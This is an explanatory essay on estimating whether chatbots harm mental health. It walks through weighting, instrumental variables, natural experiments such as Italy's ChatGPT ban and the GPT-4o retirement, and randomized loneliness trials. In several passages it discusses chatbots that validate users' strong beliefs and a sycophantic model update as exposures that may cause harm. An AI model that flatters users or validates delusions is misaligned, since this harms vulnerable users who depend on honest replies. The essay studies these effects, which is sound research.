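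*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) explains a method that reaches the same answer by weighting people. A marginal structural model describes the average potential outcome under each series of exposures. To estimate it, researchers weight each person by one divided by the probability of the exposure they received, given their history. Strong believers had a 75% chance of validation in summer, so each one who got it counts as 1.33 people. Weak believers had a 25% chance, so each one who got it counts as four. The 450 strong and 100 weak believers who were validated therefore count as 600 and 400, the mix of beliefs that validation in spring had produced, and 12% of this weighted group come to harm. In the weighted population, strong believers are no longer more likely than weak believers to get validation in summer.

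Epidemiologists developed these methods for cases such as HIV treatment, where a patient's blood counts reflect earlier treatment and also influence whether a doctor prescribes more. *An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) uses an invented example in which treatment throughout raises the count of an immune cell by 50.0 on average. A simple comparison gives 60.9, a regression that adjusts for the level of virus during treatment gives 42.6, and three g-methods all give 50.0.

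An ordinary regression can mislead even if the replies have no effect on harm. Suppose an unmeasured, emerging illness both strengthens people's beliefs and leads to harm. Among people with strong beliefs in June, those who got validation in spring may believe strongly because of the chatbot. Those who got questions are more likely to be ill, since something other than the chatbot must have strengthened their beliefs. Adjusting for June belief, which is a collider here, would therefore make validation look protective.

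### People with no one to compare them with

The g-methods require researchers to measure every confounder at each step. In one respect, this is easier with chatbots than with medicine. A doctor may notice something about a patient that never reaches the records, but a chatbot's response policy has only the history to go on. A company that stores the whole history, including the memory notes, therefore has everything that could have influenced a reply, apart from chance. (This doesn't cover the user's own decisions, such as whether to come back tomorrow, which may depend on things that no log contains.)

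But if the history determines the reply, two users with the same history never get different replies, and positivity fails. Suppose the chatbot had validated every strong belief over the summer. The third row of the table would then be empty, and the g-formula would lack the 12% it takes from that row. A regression could still produce a figure by assuming, with no evidence from the data, that validation does the same harm to strong believers as to weak ones.

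Robins and colleagues warn against using marginal structural models in such cases. Their example is a study of an industrial chemical in which nobody who is off work is exposed. They recommend a related method, *g-estimation*, which still works, but only by using a model to extrapolate from people whose exposure did vary.

Researchers might restore positivity by treating similar histories as equal, for example by grouping users who have the same score for strength of belief. Each group would then include some users who received validation and others who received questions. But the chatbot probably responded to some detail that the score leaves out, such as how frightened a user sounded, and this detail may also predict harm. Grouping would therefore reintroduce confounding, except where the replies differed by chance.

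Weighting is less reliable for long conversations. If each of twenty replies has an even chance of being validating, only about one user in a million will get validation every time, and a weighted analysis would count that person as about a million people. Researchers can use less extreme weights and assume that harm depends only on the number of validating replies, but this again treats mild and emphatic endorsements as the same.

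Positivity can also fail when researchers compare users with non-users. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations of characteristics and exposure that can't occur from those that are missing from the data by chance. A larger sample helps only with the second kind. If nearly everyone who is isolated, sleepless and paranoid now talks to a chatbot, even a very large sample may contain no comparable non-users. Leaving such people out makes the comparison fairer but changes the estimand. The Replika study excluded 43% of its users this way, so its results describe Replika users who resemble other people on Reddit. The study doesn't report whether the excluded users were the more vulnerable ones, whom we would most want to know about.

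### Records that would help

The most useful addition would be data on each person from before they first used a chatbot. A company knows when each person opened an account, and that date is a much better treatment date than a first forum post. If researchers could link it to medical records or earlier surveys, they could see who was already ill and whose problems were getting worse before they opened the account. Ideally, they would have several measurements from the months before that date.

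A *negative control* can reveal whether matching has failed. One kind is an outcome that the suspected confounder can affect but the chatbot can't. For example, using Replika doesn't cause a relative's death, so if Replika users were still more likely than their matched controls to have lost a relative in the past few months, the two groups would differ in a way that matching had missed. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with a false start date six months before the real one. If future users diverge from the controls between the two dates, the app can't be the reason. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a confounder may not affect the outcome or the period that the researchers chose.

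Comparing a person with herself removes lasting differences between people, as the random-intercept model does. Researchers could compare a woman's sleep on nights when she used a chatbot with her sleep on nights when she didn't, or her mood after using each of two products. This works for effects that appear quickly and fade, but not for a first episode of psychosis or a suicide. It also doesn't remove the influence of changing circumstances. If she uses the chatbot when she is already upset, she will sleep worse on those nights even if the chatbot does her no harm. To separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of her distress, researchers need something that influences when she uses the chatbot but is unrelated to how she feels.

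## Instrumental variables and natural experiments

Researchers call such an influence an *instrument* if it also affects the outcome only through chatbot use. In an invented example, a phone company holds a lottery for its customers and gives the winners a free year of a companion app. By the end of the year, 60% of the winners and 20% of the other customers have used the app, and 1.2% of the winners and 1.0% of the others have come to harm. Because chance decided who won, the winners were on average no lonelier at the start than the other customers, even though people who used the app may have been lonelier than those who didn't.

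### The conditions and the Wald formula

The lottery must meet four conditions. *Relevance* means that winning changes how many people use the app, which the company can check in its records. *Independence* means that winners and losers are alike in everything else that affects harm, as a fair draw ensures on average. *Exclusion* means that winning affects harm only by getting people to use the app. It would fail if the prize also included unlimited data and winners stayed up all night watching videos. *Monotonicity* means that winning doesn't deter anyone from using the app, so nobody who would have paid for it refuses it because it is free.

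If all four hold, the Wald formula, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, gives the effect of the app:

effect = (harm among winners − harm among losers) / (use among winners − use among losers)

= (1.2% − 1.0%) / (60% − 20%) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 percentage points

To see why, divide the customers into three groups: 20% use the app whether or not they win, 40% don't use it even if they win, and 40% use it only if they win. The lottery changes nothing for the first two groups, so the whole difference of 0.2 points must come from the third, whom researchers call *compliers*. The app must therefore raise compliers' risk by an average of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 points, which is the *complier effect*. The 0.2-point difference between all winners and all losers, whether or not they used the app, is the *intention-to-treat effect*.

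Monotonicity matters because people who do the opposite of what the instrument encourages can cancel out the effect on compliers. Suppose 50% of customers use the app only if they win, and 10% use it only if they lose. Winning then raises use by 40 percentage points. If the app raises risk by 0.5 points in the larger group and 2.5 points in the smaller one, the groups contribute +0.25 and −0.25 points to the difference in risk between winners and losers. The formula therefore gives zero even though the app harms both groups.

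Exclusion is usually the hardest condition to defend, because data can't confirm it. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) reports an experiment that offered GPT-4 to students in a very large programming class. It relies on the argument that the offer could hardly affect exam marks unless students took it up. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service staff at Alibaba, considers the possibility that access to an AI assistant affects staff even when they don't use its suggestions.

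Small violations can greatly bias the estimate because the formula divides by the change in use. If the unlimited data caused 0.1 of the 0.2 points, the true complier effect would be 0.25 points, half the estimate of 0.5. The problem is worse when few people respond to the instrument. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), only 17.1% of the patients who were offered a medical chatbot used it, and the estimated effects on compliers were about five times the intention-to-treat effects, so any bias would have grown by the same factor.

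Detecting rare harms also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.0% and 1.2%, the phone company would need about 43,000 customers in each group.

### When Facebook reached the colleges

The best-known natural experiment on technology and mental health is Facebook's staged rollout to American colleges. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in stages, and students could join only with an email address from an admitted college. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national student health survey. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes at colleges that gained access with changes at colleges whose access stayed the same.

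Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics predicted a higher risk of mental illness.

Selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and their students already had worse mental health, so the rollout was not random. Difference-in-differences removes lasting gaps like this one, and the researchers found no sign that mental health at the groups of colleges had been diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

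The 0.085 is the effect of Facebook's arrival on everyone at a college, including students who never joined. This design doesn't use the Wald formula, because the survey has no data on who had a Facebook account. About 85% of students joined, so dividing 0.085 by 0.85 would give an effect of 0.10 on those who did. But that calculation requires the exclusion restriction, which probably fails because a student who stayed off Facebook could still have felt worse when her friends started arranging their parties there.

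The exclusion restriction would be easier to defend for chatbots, since most people's chats don't involve their friends. But ChatGPT opened to most of the world at once in November 2022, so researchers have had to look for other events that changed who could use a chatbot.

### Outages

When ChatGPT goes down, people who would have used it can't, whatever their state of mind. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting used outages to study 113 students on two programming courses at a Dutch university in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024). They scored how closely each homework answer resembled code written by ChatGPT, and calculated how long ChatGPT was down while the student worked on the question. Slow students are more likely to run into an outage, so the researchers adjusted for time taken.

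Outages made students' answers less like ChatGPT's. In an ordinary regression, handing in an answer identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.02 lower on each later question. With outages as the instrument, the immediate benefit was no longer statistically significant, and the loss on each later question was 0.06. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the immediate benefit may not have been real, since a correct answer can resemble ChatGPT's code even if the student wrote it alone.

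Nobody seems to have used outages to estimate an effect on mental health. They could improve the night-by-night comparison of sleep described earlier, provided that researchers adjusted for the hour and the day, because heavy traffic may cause outages. But a few hours without ChatGPT hardly change a year of use, so outages can't reveal the effects of long use. They may also violate exclusion, because users who are upset by an outage may lose sleep over it, apart from any effect of using the chatbot less. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of a global outage in December 2024, found emotional attachment as well as practical reliance among users.

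### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where the data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and allowed it back on 28 April. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the authority acted after a report of a data breach. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues argue in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban makes a good natural experiment because it was meant to enforce privacy law, not to respond to economic conditions. It wasn't a response to Italians' mental health either, so independence is plausible.

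The relevance of Italy's ChatGPT ban as an instrument is less certain. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italians quickly turned to tools that hide a user's location, which can get around a ban. Other chatbots, including Claude and Google's Bard, stayed available. People who switched to one of these stopped using ChatGPT but not chatbots, so the ban is a stronger instrument for ChatGPT use than for chatbot use in general.

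The ban's estimated effect can also depend heavily on the outcome measured. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky examined over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that Italians' releases of finished software fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban. Such releases are rare, and other measures of output showed no significant change. Their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and uses different measures. It found that less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, while experienced ones did slightly less routine work.

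None of these studies measured mental health, and one that did would have to detect a very small change. Suppose that 5% of Italians were using ChatGPT, that half of them stopped during the ban, and that using it doubled a person's monthly risk of a crisis. Even if the extra risk disappeared as soon as people stopped, the national rate of crises would fall by only 2.4%. ChatGPT was also four months old at the time of the ban, so hardly anyone could have had the long, personalized history that now worries clinicians.

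### Losing a companion

In February 2023, Italy's regulator also ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts in the Replika community before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), the share of posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Some of this increase may reflect a change in who was posting, since people in distress had a new reason to write.

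The change clearly hurt people, but that doesn't show whether Replika had been good or bad for them before February. The removal is not a valid instrument for intimate chat. Exclusion requires that it affect users' mental health only by reducing such chat, but it also made users feel that a partner had rejected them.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o has the same flaw. OpenAI removed the model for most ChatGPT users in early August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that carried the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and some users described grief or the loss of a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the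 27% can't be used to estimate how common such attachment was among GPT-4o users, but grief among even some of them is enough to violate exclusion.

The resulting error can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose that withdrawing a companion chatbot cuts use from 60% to 20%. Among the 40% who stop, stopping lowers the risk of harm by 0.5 percentage points, but losing the companion raises it by 0.8, for a net increase of 0.3. Harm in the whole group rises by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 points while use falls by 40 points, so the Wald formula gives 0.12 / −0.4 = −0.3. The estimate therefore implies that using the chatbot lowers risk by 0.3 points, when it actually raises risk by 0.5.

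Independence is also doubtful for the withdrawal of GPT-4o. A Wall Street Journal story carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that OpenAI first tried to retire the model while the media were reporting on delusional users, and that officials later cited the difficulty of containing its harmful effects as one reason for dropping it. So the company acted partly because harm seemed high. If reports of harm fell afterwards, the cause could be the withdrawal, new safety features, or the end of a spell of unusually bad press.

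In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 30 occasions on which a company had altered or ended users' relationships with a chatbot, and analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. They estimated each community's trend over the 90 days before each event, used forums about films, mental health and Alexa to allow for wider changes, and measured any jump on the day of the event. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Expressions of suicidal thoughts rose more when the company had removed something that sustained the relationship.

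The average probably overstates the effect of a typical product change. Do and colleagues included an event only if users had lost the companion or the platform entirely, or if the event had provoked a documented negative reaction. This was sensible for studying disruptions, but it left out changes that nobody minded.

Replika's reversal may allow a better comparison than its removal of role-play. In March 2023 the company let users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. Someone who signed up on 31 January got this choice, unlike someone who signed up a day later, and neither could have known that the date would matter. Both had also had only days to grow attached, so loss would play a smaller part. But comparing such new users would reveal little about people who had been with a companion for years. The earlier version may also have differed in more than role-play.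 In Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, the company's chief executive acknowledges complaints that the update had erased the companions' personalities.

### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

Even if losing a chatbot caused no distress, withdrawing it would measure the effect of stopping, whereas most people who ask whether chatbots cause harm want to know the effect of starting. One man has three potential outcomes: Y(never) if he never uses a chatbot, Y(continues) if he starts and carries on, and Y(stops) if he starts and later gives it up.

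effect of starting = Y(continues) − Y(never)

effect of not stopping = Y(continues) − Y(stops)

The two are equal only if stopping returns him to where he would have been without the chatbot. If he has lost his friends, they won't all come back when he deletes the app, and a delusion that developed in his conversations may persist after they end. In both cases, measuring the effect of a withdrawal would understate the chatbot's harm.

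*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of programmers during Italy's ban, separately estimates the effects of imposing and lifting the ban. This helps check whether resuming use undoes the effect of stopping, but someone who returns to ChatGPT after four weeks is not a new user.

A randomized experiment shows that giving up chatbots doesn't always hurt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

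This is the opposite of what happened when Replika changed, but the two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues' participants knew they would get their chatbot back, and 84% used it mostly for productivity. They had also agreed to abstain for $40 a week, so the experiment excluded anyone who would have refused to give up a companion for that amount.

Character.AI's age limit could provide evidence about the effects of starting to use a chatbot. The company announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Researchers could compare people just below and just above 18 on the day the bar took effect. Turning 18 changes other things too, so they would need to subtract the difference in outcomes between the same ages in earlier years. The bar also took companions away from teenagers who already had them, and Do and colleagues cite evidence that some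 found this highly distressing. To exclude the effects of that loss, researchers could restrict the comparison to people who had never had an account, among whom 18-year-olds could start using Character.AI and 17-year-olds couldn't.

The instrument would be weak, however, because few people who had never tried Character.AI would start in the following months, some 17-year-olds would lie about their age, and others would go to a different chatbot. Those who waited could join when they turned 18, so the comparison would measure the effect of starting now instead of some months later.

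### Who the compliers are

An instrumental variable estimate measures the effect only on people whose behaviour the instrument changes. In the phone company's lottery, the estimate of 0.5 points excludes the effect on the 20% of customers who would use the app anyway, so it would be the same even if the app drove all of them into a crisis. These customers probably include most of the heavy, attached users.

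Researchers can't identify individual compliers, because they never see what a winner would have done if she had lost. But they can describe compliers as a group. Suppose that one customer in ten is vulnerable, and that winning raises use among vulnerable customers from 70% to 80%. Vulnerable compliers are then 10% of 10%, or 1% of all customers. Since compliers make up 40% of customers, only 2.5% of them are vulnerable. Of the people who would use the app whether they won or lost, 35% are vulnerable.

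Most of the natural experiments above would miss attached users in this way. During Italy's ban, people who depended on ChatGPT had the most reason to get around it. But the retirement of GPT-4o was hard to avoid. To Vima reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still talking to the model every day, and they had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a menu for each new chat. The compliers for the retirement are therefore likely to include many very attached people, although some tried to get around it too. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, users describe recreating the model through the API, and a psychologist compares its loss to losing a close friend.

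A mild instrument, such as a discount or a short outage, causes little distress of its own but leaves attached users' habits unchanged. A withdrawal strong enough to change those habits also distresses these users directly, because it takes away something they love, so the exclusion restriction fails for the people we most want to study.

### Selection according to expected gain

The economist James Heckman has long stressed that people choose a treatment partly because of what they expect to gain from it. If their expectations are even roughly right, those who choose it most readily will respond to it differently from those who need persuading. Two valid instruments, such as a discount and an invitation from a friend, can then produce different estimates, because people swayed by money may respond to the treatment differently from people swayed by their friends.

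Heckman and Edward Vytlacil built a fuller account on the *marginal treatment effect*, which is the average effect on people who are just on the borderline between using something and not using it. Imagine all the phone company's customers in a line, with the keenest at position 0 and the most reluctant at position 1. If v is a position in the line,

MTE(v) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people at position v

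If 20% of customers use the app, the person at 0.2 is on the borderline. A prize that raises use to 60% moves the borderline to 0.6, and the Wald formula gives the average of MTE(v) for v between 0.2 and 0.6. The monotonicity condition is equivalent to assuming that everyone keeps the same place in line.

Suppose the company had offered two prizes, a half-price subscription and a free one, and that the app's true effects were as follows.

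| Customers | Share of all customers | Effect on risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use the app at full price | 20% | 3.0 points |
| Use it only if it is half price or free | 20% | 0.8 points |
| Use it only if it is free | 20% | 0.2 points |
| Never use it | 40% | 0.1 points |

The rate of harm would be 1.00% among customers with no prize, 1.16% among those offered half price and 1.20% among those offered the app for free. Comparing the first two groups gives 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8 points, and comparing the last two gives 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 points. The single estimate of 0.5 points is the average of the two. With two prizes instead of one, researchers can see that the app does more harm to keener users, so it may harm the keenest users even more.

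They still can't observe the 3.0-point effect, because no prize takes use below 20%. To estimate it, they would have to extrapolate from the rise between 0.2 and 0.8, and they can't learn from the data how steeply that rise continues. The average effect on all customers, 0.84 points, also depends on the groups that neither prize affects.

Alternatively, the keenest users may be people who know that a companion helps them through the night, and they may come to the least harm. But expected gain is separate from harm. A man may correctly expect comfort tonight without foreseeing that in a year he will have stopped calling his brother. Heckman's approach doesn't determine which pattern holds, but it shows that a natural experiment on reluctant users can't determine it either.

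### An instrument for use says little about disposition

A natural experiment could meet every condition and show that a chatbot raises compliers' risk by 0.5 points without showing that the chatbot's sycophancy is to blame. The experiment compares having the chatbot with not having it, and the chatbot brings many things at once, including flattery, company, advice and a reason to stay up late.

The instrument gives Y(π) − Y(no chatbot), where π is the chatbot's response policy. A claim about sycophancy requires Y(π) − Y(π′), where π′ is the same policy made less sycophantic, and no amount of data on who used the chatbot can identify that difference. For example, a 0.5-point effect of use could come entirely from flattery, in which case a franker version of the chatbot would be safe. It could also come entirely from lost sleep, in which case the franker version would do the same harm because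 people would stay up just as late.

Researchers need an instrument that changes only the model's disposition. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 doesn't meet that condition, since users complained that the new model was less creative as well as colder. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 comes closer. It changed the model's manner without taking the model away, which is why Do and colleagues class it as a minor threat to users' relationships. But OpenAI reversed the update within days, which left little time for harm to develop. To Vima describes the restored version as still sycophantic, so the comparison is between more flattery and somewhat less. Some users also spent those days trying to get ridiculous compliments out of the model, which is not the kind of exposure that worries psychiatrists.

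A chatbot's memory feature might offer a better opportunity. If a company released it in one country months before another, researchers could copy the Facebook study and compare the change in users' mental health in the two countries. Nobody would lose a companion, and independence would be plausible if privacy law caused the delay. Exclusion would require that the company release no other feature at the same time. Researchers would also have to wait for the memory to accumulate information about users, since it would start empty.

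Release by subscription tier is less promising, because people choose whether to subscribe, perhaps out of attachment to the chatbot. If paying users get memory first, the later date when free users get it is more useful, because free users don't choose that date. Researchers can compare them with subscribers, who already have memory, to account for anything else that changed that month. But memory's effects on subscribers may still be growing, as Facebook's effects grew over several semesters, and this would distort the comparison. A company could avoid the problem by choosing at random which users get memory first.

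## Trials that assign people to talk with a chatbot

Researchers can decide at random who talks with a chatbot, rather than wait for a lottery or an outage, so that people's earlier loneliness doesn't affect which group they join. Zhao and colleagues did this by taking AI away from regular users, but most other trials ask people to chat.

### A conversation a day for 28 days

The largest of these trials took place in France in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The chatting group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial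 had 12,365 participants, half in each group, and that the chatting group found their conversations pleasant.

A trial this large can detect very small effects. In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers calculated that 4,000 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If chatting raised loneliness by that much, a random person from the chatting group would be lonelier than a random person from the other group about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if chatting had no effect. So a statistically significant result in this trial need not mean a large average change, though even when the average change is small, a few people can change a lot.

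The main estimate is the intention-to-treat effect. It is β in this equation, where *asked* is 1 for the chatting group and 0 for the control group:

loneliness after = α + β × asked + γ × loneliness before + (age, gender and other characteristics) + error

Researchers count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who did not do as asked. Counting only the people who complied could hide harm. Suppose 1,000 people agree to chat, 300 feel worse within a week and quit, and the other 700 feel fine. Comparing only those 700 with the control group would leave out everyone the chatbot had upset.

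Including everyone in the comparison dilutes the estimate, as in the phone company's lottery, because some people in the chatting group don't chat and some in the control group do. Under the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the control group could keep using AI as before, though Fréget and colleagues report that their request to chat still raised personal use of AI substantially. Participants privately counted the days they chatted, so an estimate of the complier effect would depend on how accurately they counted.

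Dropout is another problem, because randomization makes the groups alike only at the start. The plan allowed for one participant in five to skip the final survey. In a pilot with 1,000 people, the two groups dropped out at similar rates, but the researchers also planned a check called *Lee bounds*. Suppose that 80% of the control group and 76% of the chatting group answer the final survey. The control group then has 5% too many respondents (4 out of 80). The researchers would remove its loneliest 5% and recalculate the effect, then repeat this with its least lonely 5% instead. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the two results lie about 0.11 standard deviations above and below the original estimate. A four-point gap in response rates could therefore cast doubt on an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

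Participants also chose their own tool, such as ChatGPT or Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. The trial therefore measured the effect of daily personal chatting, not of any one model. Its estimate averages over many response policies, weighted by how often French adults picked each one. We can't use it to find out whether ChatGPT or Le Chat did more harm. The trial randomized who would chat but not which chatbot they used, so comparing ChatGPT users with Le Chat users would bring back self-selection.

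It's also unclear how much of the effect came from using a chatbot. Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues predicted that daily conversations might either help people sort out their feelings or encourage them to dwell on their problems. Spending part of every day writing about worries in a diary may also make someone feel worse, and the control group had no similar task. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody. This would explain the extra dinners alone, but the researchers can't check it because they never saw the conversations.

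### A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

A smaller trial at the University of British Columbia did include a kind of diary. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, assigned 296 students in their first semester to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to behave like an ideal supportive friend. (Two of them, Folk and Dunn, also ran the year-long survey described earlier.)

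According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% both among those who texted the chatbot, Sam, and among those who kept a journal. Without the journal group for comparison, Sam might have seemed to cause the 2% drop. PsyPost reports that students' bad moods eased right after they texted Sam, much as they did after texting a person, but that the relief from texting Sam did not make them less lonely over time.

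Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. One of the researchers suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Another, simpler explanation is that the paired students got more than texts from a stranger. Metko's newsletter summary of the trial mentions that they met in person at the start, so each had gained an acquaintance at their own university who might become a friend. They were also the group most likely to keep texting after the trial.

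Each group had only about 99 students. By the formula that Fréget and colleagues used, a comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would make smaller effects detectable, but probably not one as small as 0.06. So Sam could have made students slightly lonelier than the journal did without the researchers noticing.

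Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran a trial of similar size, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They paid 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Word games make a good comparison because they take the same time and also involve words on a screen, but don't provide company. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, which they measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with other people. With about 90 people per group, this trial could also have missed a small or moderate effect.

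De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable results, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, which Ben Tappin describes in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, they assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking with GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model), talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and did not fall in the other two. In a week-long experiment, people who talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes a day were less lonely than a control group on most days.

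De Freitas and colleagues also varied the chatbot's instructions. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a bot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a warm, friendly one had the largest. All of these groups had a bot to talk to, but its replies differed. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the short-term effect of the replies themselves, over a few minutes, which the French trial can't provide.

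### Why the results differ

| Trial | Assigned to | Compared with | Length | Loneliness by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | GPT-3 | YouTube or sitting with thoughts | 15 minutes | Lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues | GPT-3 | Anonymous stranger | 15 minutes | About the same |
| Li and colleagues | Sam | One-sentence journal | 2 weeks | About the same |
| Li and colleagues | Sam | Fellow student | 2 weeks | Higher |
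| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Tool of their choice | Life as usual | 4 weeks | Higher |

A chatbot's measured effect depends heavily on the comparison group. In the Canadian trial, the students, the chatbot, the questionnaire and the length were the same in both comparisons, yet Sam was no worse than a journal and clearly worse than a fellow student. Tappin argues that to learn a chatbot's effect on society, we have to compare it with whatever people would otherwise be doing. Life as usual, which for most people includes dinners with friends as well as evenings on YouTube, comes closest to that. The French trial used it as the comparison, which is one of the trial's strengths.

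A poorly chosen comparison group can also make a chatbot look more helpful than it is. Tappin's example is Therabot, a chatbot that experts designed to treat mental illness. Over four weeks, its users' symptoms improved more than those of people the researchers had put on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may itself make symptoms worse, so part of the difference may have come from the wait.

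The length of a trial and the timing of its questions probably matter as well. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at the end of a conversation or on the same day, while Fréget and colleagues asked after four weeks. A man who feels better for an hour after each chat but sees his friends a little less every week would count as an improvement in the first kind of trial and as a harm in the second. The French participants, who enjoyed their conversations and ended up lonelier, fit this pattern, and so do the Canadian students, whose moods improved but who did not become less lonely. People who gave up AI provide some further support. When Zhao and colleagues asked them how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

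The participants differed too. First-semester students have left their old friends behind and are surrounded by others in the same position, so introducing two of them to each other may help more than introducing two French adults with settled lives. Almost none of these trials studied people who had sought out a companion. Someone who opens a chatbot because a researcher asked her to may benefit less from it, and be harmed less by it, than someone who can't sleep and has nobody to call.

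The trials also used different models, from GPT-3 to the ones French adults were using in 2026. No trial varied the comparison group, length, participants and model separately, so we can't tell how much each affects the results. But only the choice of comparison group has changed the result within a single trial, and this happened in two trials.

### Self-selection inside a randomized trial

Randomization protects comparisons between the groups as assigned, but not every comparison researchers make. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to nine conditions, combining three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Every condition involved ChatGPT,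 so the trial could compare ways of using it but couldn't compare using it with not using it. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but without a group that didn't use the chatbot, we can't attribute the change to ChatGPT.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported differences between the conditions. MIT Media Lab announced that voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly but with worse outcomes when they used it for longer each day. It also announced that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence on the chatbot. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but it does report worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever condition they were in.

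The reason for the change is that in the March version, Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's daily chat time, which the assigned condition had affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 minutes with the engaging voice.

A text user and a voice user who each chat for six minutes a day may not be comparable. Six minutes is much longer than is typical for the text group but slightly shorter than is typical for the voice group. If lonely people tend to chat longer, the text user is probably the lonelier of the two. The six-minute users in the two groups can therefore differ even though random assignment made the groups alike overall.

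In an ordinary regression, the difference between the groups splits exactly into two parts:

difference between groups = difference at equal use + (loneliness per extra minute × 1.81)

Suppose neither the voice nor the time spent chatting affects loneliness, but lonely people chat longer, so each extra minute goes with 0.1 points more loneliness. The groups are then equally lonely on average, so the left-hand side is zero. The second part on the right is 0.18, so the difference at equal use must be −0.18. A researcher who adjusted for use would wrongly conclude that the engaging voice lowers loneliness by 0.18 points and that each minute of chatting raises it by 0.1.

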